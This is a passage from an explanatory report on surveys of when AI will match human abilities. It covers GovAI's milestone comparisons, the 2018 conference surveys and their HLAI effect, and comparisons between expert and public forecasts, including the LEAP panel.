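So "13 of 18" is a fragile result, but the three largest shifts in the mathematics and writing milestones don't depend on the method, because they also appear among respondents who were asked for a number of years. Their median fell from 35 years to 12.5 for the Putnam competition, from 50 to 20 for theorems, and from 30 to 15 for a bestseller.

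Each of these forecasts comes from only a few dozen people. When the milestones are tested individually, with no correction for testing 18 of them, only the Putnam shift is significant on both measures of the gap between curves. The bestseller narrowly misses significance on both, and the theorems aren't close. When Zhang and colleagues tested all the milestones together, the results mostly pointed to a real difference between the surveys if the gap was measured by the area between the curves, but not if it was measured by the greatest vertical distance.

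The panel was too small to show whether individuals changed their minds about the milestones. Its members forecast the same milestones as in 2016, but only one to ten people forecast each one in both years. Only one researcher did so for the bestseller milestone, moving the date from 2066 to 2086. The group's dates moved earlier for only eight of the 18 milestones, and there was no significant change overall. The earlier dates in the main samples may therefore reflect the views of different people, as in any comparison of separate samples.

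The 2023 AI Impacts survey kept the word "feasible" and the original 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues compared its forecasts for 18 tasks with the 2016 results and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. This is again partly because people can't forecast a date that has already passed, but it still adds to the suspicion that GovAI's change of years accounts for some of the movement in 2019.

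### Why HLMI didn't come closer too

Researchers did not move their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier, even though they thought AI would soon write bestsellers and win mathematics contests.

Under the 2016 definition, HLMI arrives only when AI can do the hardest task. A researcher who thinks that task is plumbing or surgery therefore has no reason to change their forecast when AI gets better at writing essays. The argument is weaker under GovAI's threshold of 90% of tasks, but it still applies because manual work makes up far more than a tenth of what people do for a living.

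Some of the 2016 milestone dates may also have been too late. By GovAI's method, the 2016 respondents expected HLMI in 2058, slightly before they expected AI to write a bestseller (2059) or match the best Putnam entrants (2060). This makes little sense, because machines that do every task better than human workers should already be able to write a bestseller. In 2019, respondents expected both milestones more than 25 years before HLMI. Researchers could have corrected these dates without changing their minds about when HLMI would arrive.

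The puzzle may also be partly an artefact of the questions. GovAI shortened the periods for milestones but not for HLMI, which may have made only the milestone forecasts earlier.

Or perhaps researchers don't work out their HLMI dates from milestones. They may just have a general sense that human-level AI is about 40 years away, as they answered in both 2016 and 2019. Zhang and colleagues used 782 milestone forecasts from 266 people to check whether those who expected HLMI later also expected milestones later. They found no clear correlation, which fits this explanation. Their estimate implies that someone whose HLMI date is twice as far away puts a milestone only about 5% further away. The margin of error runs from 16% nearer to 31% further, so a modest link is possible, but not one close to proportional. However, noisy HLMI answers would make any true link look weaker.

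Later surveys show the same loose connection between forecasts for HLMI and forecasts for individual tasks. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved an average of one year earlier.

New surveys could separate these explanations. Giving half the respondents the old periods and half the new ones would show how much of the milestone shift came from the format. Asking which task AI will master last would show whether people who name manual work are the ones whose HLMI dates stay the same. Pollsters could also ask people how their HLMI date would change if AI wrote a bestseller next year. Asking the same people the same question a few weeks apart would show how much answers vary by chance, which would make any change over three years much easier to interpret.

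Zhang and colleagues plan to score the forecasts as AI reaches more of the milestones, and to check whether people who were right about them gave different HLMI dates from those who were wrong. They also recommend larger panels that run for longer than three years. AI Impacts moved toward this in 2022, when it contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and repeated questions they had answered before. It didn't report how this panel's answers had changed in its write-up of the survey.

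## Surveys of conference attendees in 2018

In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached attendees in person at three conferences. They collected 406 email addresses, and 164 people completed their survey. GovAI's survey a year later covered only people who had published at particular conferences. The 2018 respondents expected machines to be capable of most paid work much sooner than GovAI's respondents did, but their forecasts differed greatly between conferences.

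### Who took part

Two of the conferences, ICML (machine learning) and IJCAI (AI as a whole), were large and mainstream. The third, the Human-Level AI conference (HLAI) in Prague, was a smaller event for people interested in building machines as capable as humans.

The completion rate of 40% (164 of 406) isn't comparable to GovAI's response rate of 20%, because GovAI counted everyone it wrote to, while the 406 had already agreed to give an email address. If half the people approached had refused, the rate among everyone approached would also be 20%.

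The number of respondents is also slightly uncertain. In their 2019 paper, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report 164 complete answers but also refer to "157 experts who completed the survey", and the completion rates they give for each conference don't match their own counts. A difference of seven people would barely change a median. It matters more that it's hard to tell how much weight each conference had in the overall results. Only seven respondents were women.

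### Why the survey didn't ask about AGI

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked what share of "human tasks" AI could do, meaning all the tasks that people are currently paid to do. They never used the term AGI in their questions.

They had two reasons. A percentage of paid work is easier to picture than a machine with general intelligence. They also thought that big advances would change how later AI gets built, for example if AI systems took over research or governments funded AI on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A researcher who works on image recognition can say something about the automation of half of all tasks without having to guess at these changes, as someone forecasting AGI must.

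The survey also distinguished narrow systems from broadly capable ones. Thousands of specialised machines, such as a bookkeeping program, a translation program and a shelf-stacking robot, might together do 90% of paid tasks, although none could do another's job. This resembles what the researcher Eric Drexler calls comprehensive AI services. A broadly capable system would do all of that work by itself, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI.

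Respondents forecast five scenarios: narrow systems that can do 50%, 90% or 99% of human tasks, and a broadly capable system that can do 90% or 99%. A consistent forecaster can't expect the broad system before the narrow systems at the same percentage, because a single system that can do 90% of tasks would also meet the 90% threshold for narrow systems.

### How much work AI could already do

Before considering the scenarios, respondents estimated what share of human tasks AI could feasibly automate in 2018. The median estimate was 21.5%, rising to 40% in five years and 60% in ten.

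The answers for each date ranged from nearly nothing to nearly everything, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that they had little value as quantitative forecasts. The range was this wide even for the question about 2018, so AI specialists disagreed about what existing technology could do as well as about the future.

Part of the trouble is probably that there is no standard way to count tasks. Nursing might be one task or five hundred, and someone who counts each kind of form a nurse fills in as a separate task will find much more that software can do. "Feasibly" is also vague. One person may have taken it to mean what a well-funded lab could build with a few years of engineering, and another what a company could buy.

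The direction of change is more informative than the levels. Most estimates of automation for 2018 and for five years later were low, with a few very high ones, while most estimates for ten years later were high, with a few very low ones. Although respondents disagreed about the level in 2018, most expected a lot of automation within a decade.

### When AI could do nearly all of it

For the scenarios, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2020), in *Forecasting extreme labor displacement*, the journal version of their paper, report these medians:

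| AI can do | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of human tasks | 10 years (2028) | 25 years (2043) |
| 99% of human tasks | 15 years (2033) | 50 years (2068) |

The last few tasks account for much of the expected wait for human-level AI. Combined with the answers about the next decade, these dates imply that the share of human tasks AI can do would rise by about four percentage points a year until 2028, then two points a year until 2043, and about a third of a point a year after that. This is a rough estimate because it combines medians from different questions. It fits the idea that a few kinds of work are especially hard to automate and delay AI from meeting the strictest definitions of human-level.

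At the 10% level, the two thresholds are only five years apart. Respondents seem to have expected that if AI advanced unusually fast, it would be able to do the hardest tasks soon after the others.

The 90% threshold is close to GovAI's definition of HLMI, yet GovAI's respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060, 17 years later. The wording of the questions explains part of this gap. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people to name years, which tends to produce earlier dates, and the GovAI respondents who had to name years probably put the 50% mark at around 2050. GovAI also required machines to outperform the median paid human at each task, while Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about systems that could automate the task.

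The journal version describes the scenarios as "labor displacement", but respondents forecast what AI would be capable of, not how many people would lose their jobs to it. A company may keep its receptionists long after software could replace them, because customers like them or the software costs too much.

### The HLAI effect

Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran a regression to find out who gave early dates. Its ten predictors covered people's jobs, region of residence, gender and whether they had attended HLAI. As in GovAI's regression, the outcome was the logarithm of the number of years until a scenario has a 50% chance of having happened, so a coefficient of b multiplies the number of years by e^b.

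For a broadly capable system that can do 99% of tasks, the coefficient for attending HLAI is −0.774, and e^(−0.774) is about 0.46. HLAI attendees therefore expected this system to arrive in about 46% of the time that otherwise similar ICML and IJCAI attendees expected. For example, if someone at ICML predicted 50 years, a comparable person at HLAI would predict about 23.

| Scenario | Coefficient for HLAI | HLAI attendees' time as a share of the others' | p-value |
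|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow systems | −0.378 | 69% | 0.061 |
| 90% of tasks, narrow systems | −0.676 | 51% | 0.002 |
| 90% of tasks, broadly capable system | −0.687 | 50% | below 0.001 |
| 99% of tasks, narrow systems | −0.624 | 54% | 0.002 |
| 99% of tasks, broadly capable system | −0.774 | 46% | below 0.001 |

In 2019 Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that the conference people attended had a statistically significant effect on all their forecasts. For the mildest scenario, the effect was significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. In the journal version, they wrote more carefully that people at the different conferences had similar expectations for the coming decade, but that HLAI attendees differed on the more extreme scenarios.

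The effect remains significant in both broadly capable scenarios after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The correction covers the fifty coefficients that predict the dates people gave (ten predictors for each of five scenarios) and requires a p-value below 0.001. None of GovAI's predictors remained significant after a correction of this kind.

All ten predictors together explain only 6% to 16% of the variation in the dates people gave, depending on the scenario. Two people with the same job at the same conference could easily give dates decades apart.

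Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that HLAI attendees were less uncertain, but this may mostly reflect their earlier dates. Someone who answers 10, 25 and 60 years for the three probabilities has a range of 50 years. If they halve every answer, the range shrinks to 25 years, although they are just as unsure in relative terms. The coefficients for uncertainty, which seem to be on a logarithmic scale too, are close to those for the dates (−0.758 and −0.774 for the most extreme scenario), as you'd expect if HLAI attendees had simply shortened all their answers by the same proportion.

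Gruetzemacher and colleagues also checked for overconfidence. Of the 157 people, 41 gave at least one of the survey's short-range forecasts a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, which is hard to justify for an uncertain event. Adding this to the regression left the HLAI effect nearly as large, with a ratio of 48% instead of 46% for the most extreme scenario. The researchers considered the check inconclusive.

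In the regression, people living in Asia gave later dates than people living in North America in all five scenarios, by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 with the other predictors held constant. This is the opposite of the pattern in the AI Impacts and GovAI data, where researchers who studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner. The regression's gaps may well be due to chance, since the sample is small and each region is compared with the rest of the world rather than directly with the other. Where people live is also not the same as where they studied. Still, the conflict is a reason not to make much of either pattern.

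### Why HLAI attendees expected it sooner

The obvious explanation is self-selection. People who think human-level AI is centuries away have little reason to attend a four-day conference about it in Prague. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, which summarizes a poll of 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference, similarly describes those experts as "probably highly selected for being optimistic" about timing.

HLAI attendees might also have been better informed. Most people at ICML work on making particular methods perform better and may rarely think about what it would take to automate everything. People who have spent years on that problem could have a better sense of how much is left to do, or they could be too attached to their own project to judge it. The survey can't separate these possibilities because people chose which conference to attend.

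The overall medians depend on how many HLAI attendees were in the sample. In the journal version, their median for a 50% chance of AI that can do 90% of tasks was 15 years. Based on the regression, this is about half of what the other respondents expected, so the others probably expected it in around 30 years, or 2048. That is close to the rough figure of 2050 for the GovAI respondents who answered in the same format. Mainstream machine learning researchers may therefore have given both teams much the same answer, even though the two surveys' figures of 2043 and 2060 are far apart.

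### The questions about computing power

Two further questions were about AI hardware. Earlier in 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI had reported that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked how long this exponential growth would last. They combined the answers into a survival function, which gives the probability that the trend will continue for at least a given number of years. For ten years, the probability was more than 75%.

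Taken literally, this forecast means that computing power would grow about 20 billion-fold in ten years, because that period contains about 34 doublings of three and a half months each. If a training run cost a million dollars in 2018 and computing became a thousand times cheaper by 2028, a run that kept up with this trend would still cost about $20 trillion, roughly what the entire US economy produced in 2018. Respondents probably didn't do this calculation, and may have meant that computing power would keep growing exponentially at some rate, which is a much safer prediction.

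The other question was how much faster AI would progress if every researcher had unlimited computing power. Just over half of respondents (51.2%) thought the rate of progress would at least double. Gruetzemacher and colleagues rightly read this as a consensus that computing power helps, but nearly half the respondents thought that even an unlimited supply wouldn't double the pace. Presumably they saw ideas, data or skilled people as the tighter constraint. This was the closest the survey came to a question about how AGI will arrive, although speeding up research isn't the same as reaching AGI by scaling up existing methods.

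Gruetzemacher later used the survey in a 2020 dissertation, also called *Forecasting Transformative AI*. The dissertation also draws on interviews, an analysis of publications and a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. Gruetzemacher argues that no single technique is enough to forecast such a complex technology and that forecasters should combine judgement, statistics and scenarios.

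### The HLAI conference's own poll

The HLAI attendees also answered a second, much simpler poll, which got more press. GoodAI, a Prague company trying to build general AI, ran it with SingularityNET, an AI startup. In an interview titled *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence* (Velinger, 2018), GoodAI's chief operating officer, Olga Afanasjeva, described it as an online survey of attendees and said that midway through, more than 40% expected AGI within five to ten years.

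According to the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018), 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within 10 years, 28% thought it would take 20 years, and 2% thought it would never exist.

These figures add up to 67%. The other third presumably expected human-level AI to take more than 20 years or had no opinion, but some may have expected it in under five years. Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018) gives the first group's answer as "within five to ten years", not "within 10 years", so there may have been a separate option for under five years. Neither account gives the number of respondents. With 50 respondents, the 37% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and with 200, about 7.

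If the missing third expected a longer wait, the median answer is between 10 and 20 years. This agrees well with the 15 years that HLAI attendees gave for 90% of tasks in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, although the two surveys defined the goal differently.

The poll plausibly reflects opinion at the conference, but it is a poor guide to what AI experts in general thought, though the press presented it as one. The event drew over 500 people and combined three academic conferences, but it was not limited to experts. In *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018*, GoodAI's chief executive, Marek Rosa (2018), mentions an extra track "aimed at a wider audience" and thanks the "AI enthusiasts" who came. The pollsters also had a stake in the subject. GoodAI's *HLAI Conference* page lists SingularityNET among the sponsors and SingularityNET's chief executive, Ben Goertzel, as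 chair of the AGI conference, one of the three that merged. GoodAI described the poll modestly in *Shaping a global survey on AGI* (2018), calling it a "practice survey" for a worldwide survey of public opinion.

Goertzel told Future Timeline that "an increasing number of experts" expected machines to surpass human intelligence sooner than people commonly think. One poll can't show an increase, but the 2018 results can be compared with an older survey. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* page, Goertzel and the writer James Barrat emailed two questions to participants after a 2011 AGI conference. Sixty people replied, out of more than 200 registrations, and nearly half of them expected AGI before 2030, which was 19 years away. In 2018, about two thirds of respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years. The change is consistent with Goertzel's claim, but it is weak evidence because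 the later conference had a broader audience and the questions differed.

The speakers at HLAI were more hesitant than the poll suggests. Irakli Beridze, who headed the United Nations' centre for AI and robotics, said that AGI might never arrive. On the last day, some speakers made light-hearted guesses about when AGI would arrive, to be taken "with an entire shaker of salt" according to the World Economic Forum article. Tomas Mikolov of Facebook said 50 years, and Kenneth Stanley of Uber said between 20 and 2,000. Rosa said ten, because anything can happen in ten years. Goertzel chose 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday, and joked that he would delay AGI until then for the party.

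### Do AI researchers know what AGI stands for?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues may have been wise to avoid the term AGI. At the end of 2024, a researcher who writes as leogao bet some friends that half the people at NeurIPS wouldn't know what it was, then asked strangers there what the letters stood for. *My hobby* (leogao, 2026) reports that 63% of 38 people could answer. A few of the others guessed "artificial generative intelligence", and one suggested "Amazon general intelligence".

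Because the sample was so small, the true share of attendees who knew what "AGI" stood for could be anywhere from about 47% to 77%. Those who didn't know the acronym may still have thought about human-level AI, and some people may have known the answer but suspected a trick. Still, even at 77%, nearly a quarter of the people at one of the field's largest conferences couldn't have said what the letters meant. If a pollster asks "When will we have AGI?" without defining the term, some respondents will have to guess what it means.

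### Asking people in the corridor

The main advantage of surveying people in person at a conference is that it reaches engineers, executives and students who haven't published papers, whom GovAI's method misses. A request made in person is also harder to ignore than an email. Most of the strangers agreed to answer, according to *My hobby*, whereas at least 80% of the people GovAI and AI Impacts emailed did not.

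A pollster who approaches attendees in person can't check who is missing, as GovAI did using its list of names. People who decline leave no name and often aren't counted. The 63% excludes two people who told leogao they knew what AGI stood for but left without saying what it was.

The interviewer can also affect the results. Pollsters can't approach everyone, and they may end up choosing people who look friendly, are standing alone or speak their language. leogao always brought a companion and noticed that people's enthusiasm varied a good deal depending on who the companion was. Such differences are unlikely to affect whether someone knows an acronym, but they could easily affect who agrees to give an email address for a long survey about the future of work.

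Finally, there is no natural rule for how many people to recruit at each event. If HLAI attendees estimate 15 years and everyone else estimates 30, the typical forecast (the geometric mean) is 26 years when a fifth of the sample comes from HLAI and 21 when half does. A pollster could therefore shorten the forecast by five years just by recruiting for longer at HLAI. A survey that samples from an author list also depends on an arbitrary choice of conferences, but everyone on the list has the same chance of receiving the email.

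## AI experts and the public on the same question

Whether the public expects faster AI progress than experts do depends on the question. In surveys from 2017 to 2023, people who don't work on AI expected it to match humans roughly two decades or more earlier than AI researchers did. Newer surveys mostly cover specific outcomes, such as the share of taxi rides in driverless cars, and on these the public usually expects slower progress than experts do.

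### Readers of an article about poker

The most direct comparison is *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017), in which three groups answered the same eight questions in early 2017.

The 200 AI researchers had published at one of two general AI conferences, AAAI in 2015 or IJCAI in 2011. The 101 robotics researchers were fellows of a professional society or authors at a leading robotics conference. Walsh kept sending out questionnaires until at least 100 had replied, but doesn't report how many people in either group didn't reply.

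The lay group consisted of 548 readers of The Conversation, a website that publishes news and opinion from academics. They found the survey through an article about the poker program Libratus, called "Know when to fold 'em: AI beats world's top poker players". The article then discussed a well-known study of automation and invited readers to take the survey and help determine the "wisdom of the crowd".

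These readers represent the public poorly. Of the site's readers, 85% have a degree and 40% reported earning $100,000 or more. Those who took part had also chosen to read about a machine beating people, then volunteered for a long questionnaire about machines taking jobs.

Seven of the eight questions were about those jobs. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had estimated that 47% of US employment was at risk of automation within two decades. A small group of economists and machine learning researchers had labelled 70 occupations as at risk or not. Frey and Osborne trained a program on these labels and applied it to 702 occupations. The estimate depends heavily on the labels, so Walsh asked much larger groups to label the same 70 occupations.

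Each question listed ten occupations in random order, five that the program rated high risk and five it rated low risk. The clearest cases came first, so people wouldn't give up early.

Frey and Osborne's group had labelled 37 of the 70 occupations as at risk. Walsh's lay readers labelled 36.5 on average, the AI researchers 31.1 and the robotics researchers 29.0. The gap between the lay readers and either expert group is much too large to be chance, but the gap between the two expert groups might be (p = 0.096). If the experts are the better judges, the 47% estimate is probably too high.

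The layout may have influenced the lay answers. Someone with no opinion who split every list evenly would label 35 jobs as at risk, close to the lay average. But the lay readers' totals varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 11 jobs, so many of them must have split the lists unevenly.

### Twenty-two years apart

The last question asked for the dates at which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Walsh borrowed the definition from Müller and Bostrom, under which a computer must match or beat the typical person at "most human professions". The median answers were:

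| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics researchers | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| AI researchers | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Lay readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

*Forecasting Transformative AI* lists the 50% dates of the two expert groups in the wrong order, so some readers may have seen them swapped.

Respondents chose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and Walsh interpolated between the options to get these years. For example, if 40% of a group choose 2050 or earlier and 60% choose 2075 or earlier, the median falls halfway between the two, in about 2062. The median lay reader chose 2040 and the median expert chose 2075. The four-year gap between the AI and robotics researchers is well within what you'd expect from such coarse options.

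The experts' 90% dates are even less exact, because the last year on the list was 2100. Walsh must have assigned some date to "after 2100" to get 2109 and 2118. We can conclude only that more than half of the experts chose "after 2100" or "never". The "never" option gave sceptics a way to answer, which GovAI's format didn't.

The AI researchers' date of 2061 matches the one Grace and colleagues reported from their 2016 survey, even though Walsh used a far lower threshold, which should have produced an earlier date. This fits the suspicion that many researchers answer from a general sense that human-level AI is about 40 years away, however it is defined.

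People who thought more jobs were at risk did tend to expect HLMI sooner. Walsh describes a clear trend across respondents, though some of it may just be the difference between the groups, since the lay readers gave both higher job counts and earlier dates. The answers also fit together quite well. The lay readers thought 52% of the 70 jobs would be at risk by about 2037, and gave even odds by 2039 to a computer that can do "most" professions. The experts labelled only 41% to 44% of the jobs, which isn't most, and expected HLMI later. (The 70 jobs aren't a random sample of all work, so this is only a rough check.)

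The size of the gap depends on which experts are surveyed, because researchers who want to build AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. When Müller and Bostrom asked the same question in 2012 and 2013, the median date for a 50% chance was 2040, only a year later than that of Walsh's lay readers. Walsh points out that 72 of their 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, while only 29 were among the 100 most cited AI authors. HLAI attendees in 2018 gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of human tasks by 2033, which is earlier than the lay readers' date.

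### Two samples of the American public

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who later worked on GovAI's survey of researchers, asked a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults about HLMI. Their definition was close to the one GovAI used a year later. They reported in 2019 that the median respondent gave HLMI a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. The researchers GovAI surveyed gave it a 5% chance by 2030.

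This gap is much bigger than Walsh's, and self-selection among readers can't explain it. But a median so close to 50% is a little suspicious, because people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea. When the question is how likely HLMI is within ten years, that answer counts as a very early forecast.

The public gave even earlier dates in the Sentience Institute's nationally representative Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023, the median respondent expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed that autumn collectively put HLMI 24 years away.

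The AIMS survey didn't define any of the three terms, and respondents seem to have understood them loosely. The typical respondent expected AGI three years before human-level AI, although many specialists use the two terms almost interchangeably. Someone who had just seen ChatGPT write poems, plan holidays and explain tax law might reasonably call that "general" intelligence, or nearly so. In late 2023, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected a weak form of general AI in 2026 and a more demanding one in 2032. If AIMS respondents had something like the weak form in mind, their estimate of two years for AGI was close to the Metaculus forecast.

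That doesn't make the five-year estimate for human-level AI more credible, though, because that term is fairly clear. The typical respondent also gave the same date for superintelligence. Some may have expected AI to surpass human level within months of reaching it, but it seems more likely that many just meant "soon" both times.

### The panel where the public is slower

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel produced the opposite result. Its 339 experts and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute first invited about 2,600 people who had been especially engaged in its earlier studies. It then looked for more Republicans over 50 and more people with no education beyond high school, and weights the answers to match the US population.

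According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first three waves in 2025 included 68 forecasts for which one direction clearly means faster AI progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%, with no detectable difference in the rest. These are some of the typical answers:

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030 | 75% | 50% |
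| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| The same share of drug sales, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity or cars by 2040 | 63% | 43% |

The two groups' forecasts still overlap a great deal. If you picked one expert and one member of the public at random, the expert would forecast faster progress about 58% of the time, excluding ties. The groups largely agreed on whether AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics.

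In the drug forecasts, the public gave a higher figure than the experts for 2027 but a lower one for 2040. The public expected a sixfold rise between those years, while the experts expected a sixteenfold rise.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in April and May 2026, when it asked about the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long they take a human expert. For the end of 2026, the public's median was 3 hours and the experts' was 3.4. But the public expected AI to manage tasks of eight hours or more in 2037, seven years later than the experts did. Perhaps lay people tend to expect linear progress while experts expect it to accelerate; one expert on the panel wrote that "people fundamentally don't think in exponentials".

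On one question in 2025, the public gave the higher figure, an average of 26% for "rapid" AI progress by 2030, compared with 23% for the experts. But the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description when 2030 came, which isn't the same as the probability of rapid progress. An answer of 25% could come from somebody who expects a borderline case in which a quarter of the panel chooses "rapid", or from somebody who thinks there is a one in four chance of progress so fast that everyone chooses it, and no one otherwise.

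*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes this flaw and also argues that even the "slow" scenario is more optimistic than many other forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report in response, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, its post announcing the panel. A three-percentage-point gap on a question like this is not much evidence that the public expects faster progress.

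The 2026 wave also included a question about AGI, defined by performance in non-physical work. The median expert expected it in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, but the institute's summary gives no date for the public. The forecasts about software tasks suggest that the public's date would be later, but the public has given very early dates for AGI before, so the order may not be the same.

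### Other recent comparisons

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), like *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reports that experts expect more than the public does. Experts rated most projections about AI as more probable than the public did, though they rated some as markedly less likely. Their ratings also varied more.

The difference is even larger between the public and people who work at an AI company. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Anthropic's staff have a stake in the answer and presumably include many people who aren't researchers, so the 91% is weak evidence of what AI experts in general expect.

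Only 5% of US workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030, compared with over half of the staff. Many Americans seem to be able to imagine a machine that makes a Nobel-level discovery but can't do their job. Those views may be consistent, particularly for people who do manual work such as bricklaying. But the public's apparent optimism about AI can fall sharply when the question moves from an impressive achievement to work that people know well.

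Sacher and colleagues also found a link similar to Walsh's. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment.

The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of experts and the public is of little use here because Pew asked mainly about AI's effects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* points out that Pew collected opinions about the next twenty years but no forecasts of measurable outcomes. In the survey, 56% of experts and 17% of the public viewed AI's long-term impact favourably. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares these figures with its own, which are 33% for practitioners and 10% for the public.

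People can expect fast progress in AI without viewing it favourably. In the AIMS survey, 49% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, and the same sample expected AGI within two years.

### Why the public was early and then late

Differences in how people understand the terms probably explain a good part of the AIMS result, especially the two-year estimate for AGI. They explain less of Walsh's result, because all three groups saw the same definition and their answers were still at least 22 years apart. But people can interpret the same definition differently. A robotics researcher who reads "most human professions" may think of the months a lab spent teaching a robot to pick up a cup, while a reader of the poker article may think of office work.

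News coverage might have made Walsh's lay readers more optimistic, since they, unlike the experts, came to the survey through an article about a program beating some of the world's best poker players. Walsh could have tested this by giving a random half of the readers the questions before the article. But media exposure can't be the main influence everywhere, because the public heard far more about AI in 2025 than in 2017, yet the institute's lay panel expected less progress than the experts did.

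Rounding could account for some of the precision in the AIMS medians, because people who think "a few years" will often say two or five. But rounding can't easily turn a forecast of 24 years into one of five. In Walsh's survey, the more likely problem is the list of options. Four of the six years listed were 2050 or earlier, and someone with no firm view who picked a year near the middle would have chosen 2040 or 2050. Experts with stronger opinions would have been less influenced by the list. This could plausibly explain part of the gap, but nobody can tell how much without a second version of the list.

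Another possibility is that the lay members of the institute's panel gave low forecasts because they didn't understand the questions or didn't try very hard. The institute checked this using 832 people whose forecasts it had already scored on 24 unrelated questions, such as Meta's share price at the end of May 2025. The more accurate half of this group was indistinguishable from the less accurate half on 50% of the 68 AI forecasts. The more accurate half expected less progress on 28% of the forecasts and more on 22%, a slight tilt toward less. If carelessness had lowered the public's forecasts, the more accurate forecasters should have been closer to the experts, who gave higher forecasts. The check is limited because even the better lay forecasters may know little about AI. In an earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts did substantially better than educated lay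 people on short-range questions.

Recruitment also matters, and the surveys recruited people in almost entirely different ways. The poker readers volunteered because an article caught their interest. Most of the institute's lay panel had already stuck with demanding forecasting projects for weeks, and the median member spent 29 minutes on each survey. Members earn prizes for accuracy, which gives them a reason not to pick an exciting answer. Weighting by age, income and party doesn't make the panel typical in these respects. An ordinary sample of Americans might well give higher forecasts on the same questions.

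The experts' forecasts also changed, with the AI Impacts date for HLMI moving 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023. The public could therefore have fallen behind the experts without becoming more sceptical. There was a similar but smaller difference in the panel. When the institute repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040 after nine months, the experts' average rose by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale of how much technologies change society, while the public's rose by only 0.07. No survey has yet tracked the public's AGI dates with the same wording from 2017 to 2026, so a change in opinion can't be separated from a change in the questions.

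The most convincing explanation may be the information given with the question. The institute shows everyone historical figures where they exist. For instance, before forecasting the share of work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, people saw that the current share was about 2%. Experts can weigh that number against what else they know about AI, but lay people may have little else to go on and will naturally choose a number not far above it. The AIMS survey gave no such number, so people had only the term "artificial general intelligence" and whatever they had heard about it. The institute could test how much this matters by hiding the historical figures from a random half of its lay panel.

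## Expert panels questioned repeatedly, 2025 to 2026

As far as Zhang and colleagues knew, GovAI was the first to ask the same researchers twice for forecasts of AI progress, but it could compare only 49 people's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute is pursuing the same idea much more ambitiously with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It has surveyed the panel roughly once a month since mid-2025 and plans to continue for at least three years.

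### Who sits on the panel

The 339 experts who answered at least one of the first three surveys were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. The institute wanted the experts whom policymakers were most likely to consult, which is presumably why economists and policy specialists make up more than half. Most earlier surveys covered only people who publish AI research or attend AI conferences.

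Computer scientists qualified through their citations or top-rated conference papers. Industry staff qualified by working on leading models or at a well-funded AI company. The institute also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and 172 people recommended by other invitees.

Of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's full list, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. The other 59 panel members were probably recommended by colleagues or came from the *Time* lists. Among industry staff, the response rate was 3.5%. AI Impacts got 15% in 2023, but it asked for one questionnaire, not a monthly commitment.

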